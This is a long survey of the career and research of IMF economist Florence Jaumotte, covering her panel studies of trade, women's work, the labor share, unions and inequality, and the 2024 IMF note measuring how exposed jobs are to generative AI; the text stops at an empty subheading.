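# Florence Jaumotte: career and research on labor markets, inequality and artificial intelligence at the IMF

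## Education and career at the OECD and the IMF

Florence Jaumotte is an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where she heads the Structural and Climate Policies Division of the Research Department. She studied in Belgium and at Harvard. She has worked at the IMF since 2000, apart from three years at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris. Her research covers trade, inequality, labor markets and climate policy, and more recently industrial policy and artificial intelligence. She has written most of it with other economists.

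### Training and first research on trade

Jaumotte earned her bachelor's and master's degrees in economics at the Facultés Universitaires Notre-Dame de la Paix in Namur between 1989 and 1994, according to her IMF curriculum vitae. Her master's thesis won an award from IPPA-Bank. After a year as a researcher at the Catholic University of Louvain, in Louvain-la-Neuve, she moved to Harvard in 1995 on Belgian fellowships and completed her Ph.D. in 2000. Her advisors were Robert Barro, known for statistical work on why some countries grow faster than others, and Elhanan Helpman, a theorist of trade and innovation.

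Her dissertation was probably about how technology spreads through trade, a subject that combines the two men's interests. The first version of her paper on it came out in Louvain's discussion paper series in June 1997, when she was already a doctoral student in the United States, and the paper was circulating at Harvard in 1998. Helpman had also published on the same question in 1997.

In *Technology Diffusion and Trade*, Jaumotte (1997) tested whether knowledge spreads through trade, using data on 51 countries from 1970 to 1990. She started from a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which a country's output depends on its capital and labor, each raised to a fixed power. She then added the average output per worker of the country's trading partners, in logarithms and weighted by trade. If knowledge travels with goods, a country with productive partners should produce more than its own capital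 and labor would predict. The added term had a coefficient of roughly 0.06 to 0.08, so output was higher in countries with more productive partners, but the relationship was far weaker than one for one.

Jaumotte's estimate held when she split the sample by level of development. The split addressed the concern that the extra term might only reflect which countries were rich, as it would if rich countries traded mostly with each other. She then replaced the partners' output per worker with their physical capital and their human capital (the education and skills of the workforce), and found some evidence that human capital mattered most. In her last test, she allowed the effect of openness to trade to be nonlinear. The estimated exponent on openness was between zero and one, which means diminishing returns. With an exponent of one half, for example, doubling openness would raise the effect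 by about 41 percent.

Splitting the sample rules out one rival explanation but not others. Countries that trade heavily with productive partners are often close to them, have similar institutions and receive investment from them. This kind of regression cannot easily separate the effects of these factors from the effect of trade.

In *International Trade and Productivity Growth*, Choudhri and Hakura (2000) adapt a model from Paul Krugman that shows most clearly what "catching up" means in this literature. In each sector, productivity at the technological frontier grows at a steady rate γ. A country behind the frontier adopts the same techniques λ years late, so the leader is ahead by a factor of exp(γλ). If the frontier moves at 2 percent a year, the leader is about 22 percent more productive with a lag of ten years and about 49 percent more productive with a lag of twenty. Trade can shorten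 the lag. While the lag shrinks, the follower grows faster than the leader, and once it settles, the two grow at the same rate again. Greater openness in a sector therefore raises growth there only temporarily.

According to Choudhri and Hakura, Jaumotte's 1998 Harvard manuscript provides evidence that developing countries catch up faster when they trade more with industrial countries. Her next paper, *The Role of Inter- and Intraindustry Trade in Technology Diffusion* (1999), written with Dalia Hakura for the IMF a year before Jaumotte joined its staff, compared how well two kinds of trade do this. Interindustry trade is the exchange of products from different industries, such as coffee for machine tools, while intraindustry trade is the exchange of products from the same industry, such as different types of car. Hakura and Jaumotte expected intraindustry trade to transfer more technology,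 because a country that already makes cars has the people and plants to use what it learns from imported ones. Their tests on 87 countries for 1970–93 supported this.

The later paper by Choudhri and Hakura suggests that an average effect of trade, like the one Jaumotte estimated in 1997, can hide a good deal of variation between sectors. Using data from 44 countries, 33 of them developing, they found that more import competition in medium-growth manufacturing sectors, such as wood products and basic metals, raised overall productivity growth. More trade in slow-growing sectors, such as food and paper, had little or no effect. For the fastest-growing sectors, they found some evidence of a gain from exports but none of a gain from import competition.

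### Joining the IMF, and three years at the OECD

Jaumotte joined the IMF in 2000 through its Economist Program, which recruits economists fresh from graduate school. She spent a year in the Middle East and Central Asia Department and another in the Fiscal Affairs Department, which deals with taxes and public spending.

The IMF is an organization of about 190 member governments. It lends to members that run short of foreign currency, trains and advises their officials, and monitors their economies. This monitoring is called surveillance, and it takes two forms. In bilateral surveillance, a team follows a single country. The team visits, usually once a year, to talk to the finance ministry, the central bank and others, then writes a report with policy advice, which the IMF's Executive Board discusses. Multilateral surveillance covers the world economy, including how a rise in American interest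 rates affects borrowers elsewhere or how a tariff affects countries outside the dispute. Economists on a country team have to know one country's budget and labor code in detail, while those on the multilateral side compare dozens of countries and know less about each. Jaumotte has done both kinds of work, but has spent far more years on the multilateral side.

In 2002 she left for the Economics Directorate of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies. There she studied women's participation in the labor force. She worked with Jean-Marc Burniaux and Romain Duval to estimate how policy could change the labor supply in aging societies, and wrote four papers with Nigel Pain on innovation, research spending and patents.

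While she was in Paris, a paper of hers came out in an IMF series and may have come from her first stint there. In *Foreign Direct Investment and Regional Trade Agreements*, Jaumotte (2004) asked whether membership in a regional trade agreement with a large combined market helps a country attract more foreign direct investment (money that companies put into factories and businesses abroad). The reasoning is that a firm with a plant in one member country can sell to all of them, so the size of the whole region's market should matter as well as the size of the host country's.

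In data for 71 developing countries from 1980 to 1999, members of regional trade agreements with larger markets tended to receive more foreign investment, and the link was stronger in the 1990s, when such agreements spread. The gain was uneven, as members with a better educated workforce or steadier finances tended to draw investment away from their partners. Countries outside the agreements may also have lost some investment, since theirs tended to fall as that of members rose, but this partial correlation is weak evidence of cause. Jaumotte concluded that every member needs to bring its business conditions up to the best in the region, and she simulated how much investment an agreement between Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia might attract.

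### World Economic Outlook chapters and other IMF publications

She returned to the IMF in 2005 and worked in the World Economic Studies Division of the Research Department until 2008. Much of her work there went into the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main report on the global economy, published each spring and fall. After the opening forecasts, the report has analytical chapters on single questions, each researched and signed by a small team of staff economists. Between 2006 and 2008 Jaumotte contributed to chapters on inflation, Asia's growth, the globalization of labor, inequality, climate change and the trade and payments balances of emerging economies.

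Two measures from this period, the labor share and the Gini coefficient, recur in her later work. The labor share is the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay; the rest goes to the owners of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. The two measures can move separately. If top managers' salaries increase sharply, for example, the Gini coefficient may rise while the labor share holds steady.

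A *World Economic Outlook* chapter is part of an official IMF report, whereas working papers and Staff Discussion Notes represent only their authors' views. Working papers are published to get comments on research in progress. Staff Discussion Notes address a policy question for a wider audience, and they include Jaumotte's best-known studies of unions and of AI. A newspaper that attributes a Staff Discussion Note's findings to the IMF overstates their official status.

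### Country work and the argument over labor market advice

From 2008 to 2011 Jaumotte worked in the European Department, in its division for the euro area and EU policies and in one of its eastern divisions. As the financial crisis turned into a crisis of the euro area, she and Piyaporn Sodsriwiboon studied why the area's southern members had run up large external deficits. She then wrote a working paper on her own, *The Spanish Labor Market in a Cross-Country Perspective* (2011).

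Spain was a natural case because its unemployment rate had climbed from about 8 percent in 2007 to about 20 percent in 2010, far more steeply than in most of Europe. Economists had long pointed to two features of the Spanish system. First, permanent employees were expensive to dismiss, while about a quarter of employees had temporary contracts that firms could let lapse, so temporary workers bore most of the job losses in a slump. Second, unions and employers settled most wages by industry and province, which left a struggling firm little room to agree on different wages.

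Comparing Spain with other countries helps show the effects of labor laws, because a country's laws change slowly and its own history offers few chances to see what happens under different rules. The drawback is that Spain also differed from its neighbors in other ways, notably the size of its collapsed building boom, which makes the effects of its laws harder to isolate.

Jaumotte moved to the Multilateral Surveillance Division in 2011 and returned to labor policy in 2013, this time for the advanced economies as a group. She wrote *Labor Market Policies and IMF Advice in Advanced Economies during the Great Recession* with Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and Prakash Loungani. It came out as a Staff Discussion Note in 2013 and in the *IZA Journal of Labor Policy* in 2014. The three also wrote a column on it with the subtitle "Moving beyond mantras". The mantra was presumably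 flexibility, as unions had complained for years that by flexible labor markets the IMF meant lower wages and easier firing.

One of the note's themes was protecting workers rather than jobs. Strict dismissal rules protect jobs by keeping workers at a particular firm even when demand for its product has gone. They also make firms wary of hiring, and they do nothing for people without a permanent contract. The alternative is to allow the dismissal and support the worker with unemployment benefits and help in finding new work. The objection is that governments rarely do both at once. A government can loosen dismissal rules with one law, but decent benefits cost money every year, and most of all in a recession. Dismissal rules also give employees some bargaining power with their employer, which unemployment benefits do not replace.

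The other theme was the level at which unions and employers should bargain over pay. When each firm bargains separately, wages can follow its fortunes, so a struggling company can cut pay for a time and keep its staff. But firm-level bargaining leaves workers exposed if they lack a strong local union. A national agreement can move wages across the whole economy at once, which is useful when a shock hits everyone, and negotiators who represent all workers have reason to care about total employment. A well-known theory holds that industry-level bargaining, which lies between the two, is the worst of the three, because an industry union is strong enough to push up wages but too small to worry about the effect on the country. If that is right, Spain had reason to move, but the theory alone does not show whether it should have moved toward firm-level or national bargaining.

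Blanchard led the IMF's research, and all three authors worked for the institution whose advice they were discussing. They knew what its economists had in mind when they gave that advice, but were less well placed to judge its results independently.

### Division chief, and the turn to climate and industrial policy

Jaumotte became deputy chief of the Multilateral Surveillance Division in 2017. She became acting chief of the Structural and Climate Policies Division in 2022 and chief in 2023. Her IMF author page, *Florence Jaumotte*, whose newest entry is a post from May 2026, also lists her as chief of that division. Older profiles give earlier titles. The World Economic Forum lists her as a senior economist, and the online course provider edX, on its *Florence Jaumotte* page, calls her both deputy division chief and acting division chief.

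The IMF gave her a fund-wide award for "client focus" in 2014, and its Research Department gave her an award for innovation and creative impact in 2015. Her IMF CV lists 7,788 Google Scholar citations and an h-index of 33, which means 33 of her works have at least 33 citations each. RePEc, a large catalog of economics research, places her in the top 5 percent of its listed authors on several measures, including citations adjusted for the number of co-authors.

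Jaumotte has recently published more on climate and energy than on labor. RePEc's announcement service has sent out 23 of her papers, ten to its lists for energy and environmental economics, two to labor markets and one to artificial intelligence. The ten probably include some repeats, since the catalog lists her 2025 paper on low-carbon innovation in three series. Her climate work goes back to the *World Economic Outlook* of April 2008 and picked up after 2020, with studies of how to reach net zero emissions by 2050 without giving up growth, how green technology spreads, and who gets green jobs. In 2022 she, Jean Chateau and Gregor Schwerhoff argued for an international minimum carbon price to speed the move to clean energy and remove countries' fear that pricing carbon themselves will drive business abroad. Since 2025 she has also worked on industrial policy, the support that governments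 give to chosen firms or sectors. She wrote the Staff Discussion Note *Industrial Policies: Handle with Care* with Sandra Baquie, Yueling Huang and three other colleagues, and related papers examine the effects of such policies on trade competitiveness, firm performance and patent applications. In a May 2026 post for the IMF, she, Adam Jakubik, Samuel Pienknagura and Michele Ruta judged the benefits modest and dependent on careful design.

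## Cross-country studies of women's work, globalization, technology and unions

Four of Jaumotte's main studies examine why women's employment, workers' share of income or inequality changed more in some countries than in others. All four use panel regression, a statistical method for analyzing data on many countries over many years.

### How a panel regression works

Suppose an economist wants to know whether weaker unions raise inequality. She could compare Sweden, where most employees belong to a union, with the United States, where few do, but the two countries also differ in their schools, taxes and history. She could follow the United States alone, but there unions shrank while computers spread and top tax rates fell. A panel combines the two comparisons in one equation:

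y_it = βx_it + γz_it + μ_i + θ_t + ε_it

Here y is the outcome in country i and year t, x is the factor of interest, z is the other measured influences, and ε is whatever remains. The country fixed effect μ_i is a separate constant for each country that absorbs everything about it that stays the same throughout the period, so Sweden's lasting differences from the United States no longer affect the estimate. The year effect θ_t absorbs shocks that hit every country at once, such as a jump in the oil price. If y is inequality and x is union membership, the coefficient β shows whether inequality rose more than usual where and when union membership fell more than usual.

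Fixed effects cannot remove influences that change at different speeds in different countries. If factories close faster in one country than in another, the closures may both shrink its unions and widen its pay gaps. β will then include some of the closures' effect on inequality unless z includes a good measure of them. Inequality can also weaken unions, as when rich people use their growing incomes to lobby against them. Twenty countries over thirty years make 600 observations, but they provide much less independent information than that number suggests, because unions and inequality change little from year to year.

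### Taxes, childcare and women's work

Jaumotte wrote *Female Labour Force Participation* (2003) at the OECD, using data on 17 member countries from 1985 to 1999. She modeled the share of women in the labor force, with separate estimates for full-time and part-time work.

Jaumotte examined how governments tax a couple's second earner, usually the wife. When a couple files jointly, the wife's first euro is taxed at the rate that applies to her husband's last euro, so she may keep less of her pay than a single woman in the same job. Jaumotte found that more women worked where the tax system treated second earners more like single people. Participation was also higher where taxes gave couples a stronger incentive to share paid work.

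Childcare subsidies and paid maternity and parental leave also raised participation, while child benefits lowered it. A child benefit is a lump sum that a family receives whether or not the mother works, so it helps her afford to stay at home without making work pay better. A childcare subsidy reduces the cost of going to work.

The direction of causation is uncertain because countries where many mothers already work have more voters who want subsidized childcare. Attitudes toward working mothers may also have shifted faster in some countries than in others, which would affect both the laws and how many women work.

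An average for 17 countries can also hide differences among them. A later OECD working paper, *Drivers of Female Labour Force Participation in the OECD*, used data on 18 countries going back to the early 1980s. It supports the result on childcare, but shows a larger effect where parents also had other help, such as paid leave. The effect on full-time work was particularly strong in English-speaking and Nordic countries. Financial incentives for second earners, however, seemed to work less well where such help existed. A government with generous leave and childcare might therefore gain less from tax reform than Jaumotte's average suggests.

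### The labor share, globalization and technology

At the IMF, Jaumotte and Irina Tytell studied why workers' share of national income had fallen in rich countries. Their work appeared as a chapter of the *World Economic Outlook* in April 2007 and as a working paper that December.

They began by measuring how many workers compete in the world market. They weighted each country's working-age population by the ratio of its exports to its GDP, according to Glyn's *Explaining Labor's Declining Share of National Income* (2007). A country with 100 million people of working age and exports worth 10 percent of GDP counts as 10 million workers. If its exports rise to 30 percent of GDP and its population stays the same, it counts as 30 million.

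By this measure, the global labor force had quadrupled since 1980, and Jaumotte and Tytell (2007) wrote in *Labor Globalization* that it could more than double again by 2050. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman had earlier calculated a doubling by simply adding the workers of China, India, the former Soviet Union and other newcomers to the total. The fourfold increase partly reflects the growth of trade, so it does not mean that four times as many people were looking for work.

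Over the same period the labor share in advanced economies fell by about 7 percentage points on average, with the largest declines in Europe, Japan and unskilled sectors. To divide up the causes, Jaumotte and Tytell (2007), in *How Has The Globalization of Labor Affected the Labor Income Share*, started from a translog revenue function. This is a flexible formula in which the logarithm of national revenue R depends on the logarithms of labor, capital and prices, on their squares and on their products with one another. If employers pay workers what an extra hour of work adds to revenue, the labor share equals the percentage by which revenue rises when labor rises by 1 percent:

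s_L = ∂ln R / ∂ln L

Because the derivative of a quadratic is linear, the labor share becomes a sum of terms for labor, capital, prices and technology, which a regression can estimate. The drawback is that the assumption about pay rules out workers losing income merely because their bargaining position has weakened, a possibility Jaumotte later explored in her work on unions.

The estimates cover 18 countries from 1982 to 2002. Globalization reduced labor's share of income, but technology, especially information and communications technology, reduced it more, particularly in unskilled sectors. The effects differed between the United States and Europe. In the United States, unskilled employment held steady while the earnings gap between skilled and unskilled sectors widened by 25 percent. In Europe, pay grew at similar rates in both, but employment shifted toward skilled sectors.

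Workers' total pay can rise even when their share of national income falls. If the share drops from 70 to 63 percent, total pay still rises as long as national income grows by more than about 11 percent. Jaumotte and Tytell calculated that cheaper traded goods had raised both output and real labor compensation in advanced economies by 6 percent on average over 25 years. They concluded that globalization had left workers as a whole better off.

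The most disputed result was that countries that had cut taxes on labor, or had kept unemployment benefits from discouraging work, generally saw smaller falls in the labor share. Andrew Glyn, an Oxford economist writing for the G-24, a group of developing countries, praised the chapter for taking on the question but called this result startling. It implied that governments could trim the welfare state and raise workers' share of income at the same time.

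Glyn's objection rests on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace capital with labor when labor gets cheaper. He put the consensus estimate at about one half. At that value, if wages fall by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 5 percent more labor per unit of capital, so total pay falls by about 5 percent relative to capital income. Benefit cuts that work by lowering wages would therefore reduce the labor share even if they created jobs. The share would rise only if the elasticity were above one.

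Glyn offered other reasons why the labor share had fallen less in Britain and the United States, which had led in deregulation. Overvalued currencies had reduced the profits of companies that competed with foreign ones, and fast-rising executive salaries counted as labor income, though he considered them profits. The policy result is therefore the least certain part of the study.

The finding on technology has held up better. In *Why is Labor Receiving a Smaller Share of Global Income*, Dao, Das and colleagues (2017) attributed about half of the decline in labor's share of income in advanced economies to technological progress and to how much of each country's work was routine. They were also IMF economists, so their support is not fully independent. Pariboni and Tridico (2019) instead blamed the growing power of finance, which they saw as part of an effort by dominant classes to regain income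 and political control.

The size of the decline depends on the starting year. Bruegel's *The decline of the labour share of income* (2017) puts the labor share in advanced economies almost 4 percentage points below its 1970 level. Jaumotte and Tytell's larger figure measures the decline from the early 1980s, after a decade in which the share had risen in many countries.

*Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* raises a more basic challenge about the data, pointing out that American statistics exclude self-employed people and most housing from the corporate sector, while other countries include large amounts of both. After correcting for this, the paper finds stable or rising labor shares in every major advanced economy except the United States and Canada. It measures only the corporate labor share, whereas Jaumotte and Tytell studied labor's share of national income,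 so the correction does not carry over directly. But national accounts also count rent as capital income, so when rents rise faster than other incomes, the labor share can fall even if no employer pays workers a smaller share of its income.

### Trade, foreign investment and the Gini coefficient

Jaumotte's work with Tytell covered only rich countries. *Rising Income Inequality: Technology, or Trade and Financial Globalization?*, which she wrote with Subir Lall and Chris Papageorgiou, also covered poorer countries and measured inequality among households, which the earlier work had not done. The paper followed an October 2007 *World Economic Outlook* chapter on which Petia Topalova had also worked. The three published the paper as a working paper in 2008 and in the *IMF Economic Review* in 2013.

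Their panel covered 51 rich and developing countries from 1981 to 2003, and they used the Gini coefficient to measure inequality. They measured technology by the share of computers and communications equipment in a country's capital stock, and treated trade and cross-border finance separately.

In the results, technology had the strongest influence, and it raised inequality. The usual explanation is that computers replace some routine work and make educated workers more productive, so employers compete harder to hire them.

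More trade, by contrast, was associated with lower inequality. Standard trade theory predicts this for poor countries, where exports of crops or clothing create work for people with little schooling. It predicts the opposite for rich countries, because imports compete with the work of less-skilled people.

Foreign direct investment was associated with higher inequality. Foreign companies often set up in industries that need more skill than the local average, so they raise the pay of people who are already well educated.

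The economist calculates each force's contribution by multiplying its coefficient by how much the force changed over the period. For example, if trade lowered the Gini coefficient by 2 percent and foreign investment raised it by 3 percent, globalization as a whole would have raised it by about 1 percent. The actual effects also offset each other, so globalization's total effect was small. A study that used a single index of globalization could have missed both effects.

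The data are a weak point because household surveys record income in some countries and spending in others, and spending is usually more equal. Country fixed effects remove this difference if it stays constant, but not if a country changes its survey. Technology is also hard to separate from trade, since Jaumotte's doctoral research suggested that technology spreads through trade. If a country gets computers by opening to trade, the estimated effect of technology may include inequality that trade helped to cause. And because computers spread steadily almost everywhere, their coefficient can pick up the effects of other trends.

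### Unions and top incomes

Technology and globalization affected rich countries in broadly similar ways, but inequality rose faster in some than in others, so Jaumotte and Carolina Osorio Buitron looked at national institutions. Economists had already studied financial deregulation and cuts in top tax rates. In *Revisiting the drivers of inequality*, Jaumotte and Osorio Buitron found it surprising that the decline of unions had received so little attention.

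In the Staff Discussion Note *Inequality and Labor Market Institutions*, Jaumotte and Osorio Buitron (2015) used data on 20 advanced economies from 1980 to 2010. They looked at the Gini coefficient before and after taxes and benefits, and at the share of income going to the top 10 percent of earners, which was available for 18 of the countries. The Gini coefficients come from household surveys, which miss many of the highest incomes, while the top income shares come from tax returns. The regressions controlled for technology, competition from China, financial deregulation, top tax rates and banking crises.

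A fall of 10 percentage points in union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, was associated with a rise of about 5 percent in the top tenth's share of income, for example from 30 percent to about 31.5 percent. In the average country, the decline of unions accounted for about 40 percent of the 5-point rise in the top tenth's share, and for more than 50 percent when the regression controlled for the shift of jobs from industry to services. A 2015 IMF interview, *Linkages Between Labor Market Institutions and Inequality*, put the contribution at about half.

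The economists also looked at 13 episodes in which union density dropped sharply, by 8 points on average over five years. The top tenth's share had been stable before these drops and was 1.8 points higher five years after them. The regression would predict a rise of about 1.1 points from a starting share of 30 percent. The larger rise may reflect other changes in the same years, such as deregulation, which the comparison of episodes did not account for.

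A 10-point drop in the ratio of the minimum wage to the median wage was associated with a Gini coefficient about 5 percent higher, but with no clear change in the top share. The average contribution of minimum wages was close to zero because some countries had raised theirs while others had let theirs fall.

#### How unions might affect top incomes

Jaumotte and Osorio Buitron explained how weaker unions could raise the income share of the rich, although most economists had expected unions to matter only for low and middle earners. If workers lower down receive a smaller share of total income, the top must receive a larger one. Weaker unions may also shift income from wages to profits, and capital income is far more concentrated than wages. The OECD had put the Gini coefficient in the mid-2000s at 0.84 for capital income and 0.36 for wages. Strong unions may also restrain executive pay, since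 companies that consult workers' representatives find it harder to hand out very large salaries.

On a more favorable reading, managers with fewer union constraints run their companies better and deserve their higher pay. The regressions do not show whether this is the case or managers simply take more for themselves, and Jaumotte and Osorio Buitron left the mechanisms for future research. They also declined to recommend more unionization everywhere, because unions that protect only their own members can leave others, often the young, without jobs.

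Unions may also affect how much governments redistribute. For a given level of inequality before taxes and benefits, countries with lower union density had more inequality after them, possibly because unions mobilize voters for redistribution. But where people care less about equality, they might both leave unions and support cuts to benefits.

#### Did weaker unions cause the change?

To deal with reverse causation, the economists used instrumental variables. This method uses only the part of union density predicted by something that today's top incomes don't affect. Their simplest instrument was union density in the previous three years, and using it barely changed the coefficient, from −0.46 to −0.45. But union density changes so slowly that its past values reflect the same long trends as its present ones, so this test would probably not reveal another factor driving both unions and inequality.

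The economist Suresh Naidu had suggested their other instruments, which were based on unemployment five years earlier. High unemployment weakens unions, but less where unions run the unemployment insurance, as in Belgium and parts of Scandinavia, or where bargaining is centralized. The result held again, but it depends on the assumption that past unemployment affects top incomes only through unions. That is doubtful, because a deep slump can change profits and tax policy for years.

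They also tested rival explanations by adding controls for the government's politics, attitudes to inequality, education and the decline of industry. The link between unions and top incomes held in every test, but its size varied. The coefficient grew to −0.71 with controls for employment in industry and services, and to −0.81 in a smaller sample with a control for the size of the financial sector. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the claim that unions explain 40 or 50 percent of the rise. The link with the Gini coefficient before taxes was weaker and did not hold up well in these tests.

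The journal version, *Inequality: Traditional Drivers and the Role of Union Power*, appeared in *Oxford Economic Papers* in 2020 after review by the journal's referees. Its title drops the phrase "labor market institutions", which can include the minimum wage, and names only unions alongside the traditional explanations.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether unions reduce inequality. Baccaro (2011), in *Labor, Globalization and Inequality*, found that unions and collective bargaining no longer had a significant link with inequality within countries, except in Central and Eastern Europe. The International Labour Organization had concluded in the World of Work Report's *Labour institutions and inequality* (2008) that labor institutions still reduced inequality in most of the countries it studied. The choice of inequality measure may partly explain why Baccaro's findings differ from those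 of Jaumotte and Osorio Buitron, whose results were much stronger for top incomes than for overall inequality.

Later support came from the United States. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), Naidu, Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst and Ilyana Kuziemko used old opinion polls to identify households with union members as far back as the 1930s. They relied on the legalization of unions in 1935 and on wartime labor policy, which strengthened unions more in some states than in others. They found that unions had reduced inequality and explained a significant part of its sharp fall by the late 1940s. Their instruments are more convincing than past unemployment because the changes came from federal policy rather than from each state's own labor market. But the study covers the growth of unions in one country, while Jaumotte and Osorio Buitron studied their decline in many.

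## The 2024 study of generative AI and jobs

Jaumotte's cross-country studies examined technology that firms had already installed. In January 2024, she and seven IMF colleagues published *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a Staff Discussion Note about a technology that most firms had barely begun to use. *Gen-AI* classed almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and about 60 percent in advanced economies, as highly exposed to AI. Exposure means that the abilities a job needs overlap with what AI applications can do, not that the job will disappear.

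### From digitalization to AI

A year earlier, while taking over her division, Jaumotte co-wrote *Digitalization during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), which examined how far the pandemic had pushed advanced economies to go digital and whether the change would last. Four of its eight authors (Jaumotte, Longji Li, Carlo Pizzinelli and Marina Tavares) later worked on the AI note.

The economists measured digitalization by the share of workers who used a computer with internet access. That share rose from 56 to 61 percent in two years, with the largest increases where it had been low. In 2019 it had ranged from 38 percent in Greece to 82 percent in Sweden. The economists also estimated that the less digitalized countries would have lost a third fewer working hours in 2020 if they had matched the 75th percentile of digitalization in every sector.

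The labor market changed less than many people had expected. The share of vacancies in digital occupations rose and then fell back, and after the crisis employers were short of low-skilled workers rather than highly skilled ones. This was probably because firms had mostly bought tools for working without personal contact and had not reorganized production. Working from home lasted longer, and the share of people in Europe who usually did so rose from 5 percent before the pandemic to more than 16 percent in 2021. The economists had only two full years of data, but their result is a useful caution about AI because it shows that a technology can spread quickly without changing which workers employers want.

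### Jaumotte's role

The AI note lists its eight authors alphabetically, and its title page names no leader, though some IMF notes do. For example, the title page of *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024), a companion note on taxes and public spending by Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, credits Era Dabla-Norris and Ruud de Mooij with leading the work. Jaumotte lists the AI note in her curriculum vitae but does not say she led it.

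She presented the results on March 14, 2024, at a seminar of the IMF's office for Asia and the Pacific. But Tavares presented them in London the same day, according to LSE's *Gen-AI* (2024), and a third co-author, Giovanni Melina, did so eleven days later in a webinar, JVI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Better evidence of a supervising role is that Jaumotte authorized the release, in October 2023, of the working paper that supplied the note's new measure. Its authors also thanked her for comments. She co-wrote the note and cleared some of the research behind it, but the documents do not show that she led or co-led the study.

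### Scoring exposure and complementarity

The economists started from an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans had published in 2021. It uses O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation requires. Felten, Raj and Seamans took ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension. Crowdsourced ratings then scored how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension scores 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition, for example. The sum of an ability's ten scores is its exposure, A. An occupation's exposure is the average over its abilities, weighted by how common (L) and how important (I) each one is in the work:

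AIOE_i = Σ_j A_j L_ji I_ji / Σ_j L_ji I_ji

Suppose a job needs only two abilities, with exposures of 5 and 1. If the more exposed ability has three times the weight of the other, the job scores (3 × 5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 4.

Lawyers and telemarketers get similar scores, since both talk, listen and write for a living. The index does not show whether AI would help them or replace them. To separate the two cases, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, built an index of complementarity, θ, also from O*NET. It has six components:

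- communication, such as talking face to face or speaking in public
- responsibility for results and for other people's health
- physical conditions, such as working outdoors or close to others
- how serious errors are, and how often and how freely the worker makes decisions
- how far the work resists routine and automation
- how much education and training the job requires

θ is the simple average of the six, on a scale from 0 to 1. It runs from 0.31 for people who cut and trim materials by hand to 0.78 for oral surgeons, with a median of 0.58. Pizzinelli and his colleagues used it to adjust the exposure score:

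C-AIOE_i = AIOE_i × (1 − (θ_i − θ_min))

The adjustment doesn't change the score of hand cutters, who have the lowest θ. It lowers the score of a job with the median θ by 27 percent and that of an oral surgeon by 47 percent. Clerks have the highest adjusted exposure of any broad group, because AI can do much of their work and the six components give them little protection. Judges are also highly exposed, but few societies would let software sentence people unsupervised, so AI is more likely to speed up their work than to replace them.

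Complementarity is thus partly a forecast of which uses of AI people will accept. Pizzinelli and colleagues chose 11 of O*NET's 57 work contexts by their own judgment and warned that the index could become less relevant as AI grows more accurate and people trust it more. The 2024 note gives the example of low-income countries, where doctors are scarce and patients may welcome a consultation with AI. High complementarity also does not guarantee work. If AI lets each lawyer handle twice as many cases, the country needs fewer lawyers unless demand for legal work also grows.

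A weakness of the exposure index is its age. Felten, Raj and Seamans published it the year before ChatGPT appeared, and although it covers text and image generation, it leaves out autonomous software such as today's AI agents. Pizzinelli and colleagues compared it with other measures and found that it broadly agreed with most of them, including a later version for large language models. The exception was a measure by two Goldman Sachs economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, which was negatively correlated with it. That comparison is rough because Pizzinelli's team had to rebuild the Goldman Sachs measure from its published description.

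### Results across countries

For the 2024 note, the economists split the exposure and complementarity indices at their medians. Occupations with above-median exposure count as highly exposed and are divided into high- and low-complementarity groups. All other occupations form a third group, since complementarity matters little when exposure is low. The economists used data from the International Labour Organization to count the workers in each group. They report 142 countries, though the annex lists 125 for the averages below.

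| Of every 100 workers | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure, high complementarity | 27 | 16 | 8 |
| High exposure, low complementarity | 33 | 24 | 18 |
| Low exposure | 40 | 60 | 74 |

In advanced economies, 60 of every 100 workers are highly exposed to AI, and 55 percent of those are in low-complementarity jobs, where AI is more likely to replace tasks than to assist. Rich countries have more exposed workers because they have more managers, professionals and clerks. In India, where most people work in farming, crafts or unskilled jobs, only 26 percent are highly exposed, against almost 70 percent in the United Kingdom. In low-income countries as a group, 26 of every 100 workers are highly exposed, but 18 of those 26, or about 70 percent, are in low-complementarity jobs.

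The headline figures depend heavily on the cut-off, which is the median exposure score across occupations. If workers were spread evenly across occupations, half of them would count as highly exposed however good or bad AI was. The 60 percent figure shows that workers in rich countries are somewhat concentrated in the more exposed half. If AI became twice as capable at everything, the ranking of occupations would stay the same, and so would the 60 percent. A stricter cut-off, such as the one in the note's model of the British economy, where only the top 30 percent of exposure scores count, would give a smaller number.

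Only months earlier, Pizzinelli and colleagues had warned that the exposure index was not suited to a headline figure for how many workers are exposed, and that it would not be prudent to attempt an absolute count so early. Five of them were among the eight people who wrote the 2024 note. The note's comparisons between countries and between groups of workers are more reliable, because a relative index is designed for them.

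The choice of cut-off can greatly change how a job is classified. The note lists surgeons, along with lawyers and judges, as an example of high exposure and high complementarity, but the 2023 paper places surgeons just as clearly among the jobs with low exposure.

The economists also compared groups of workers in six countries with detailed surveys. Women are more exposed than men in most of these countries. India is the main exception, because so many women there work on farms. Women's exposed jobs are split about equally between high and low complementarity, so women face both more risk and more opportunity. College graduates are more exposed than other workers, but mostly in jobs that AI is likely to assist.

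Low-complementarity jobs are spread fairly evenly across the pay scale. Earlier automation mainly affected middle-paid jobs. High-complementarity jobs are concentrated among the best paid, so the losses from AI could fall on workers at every level of pay while the gains go mostly to those at the top.

#### The same job in different countries

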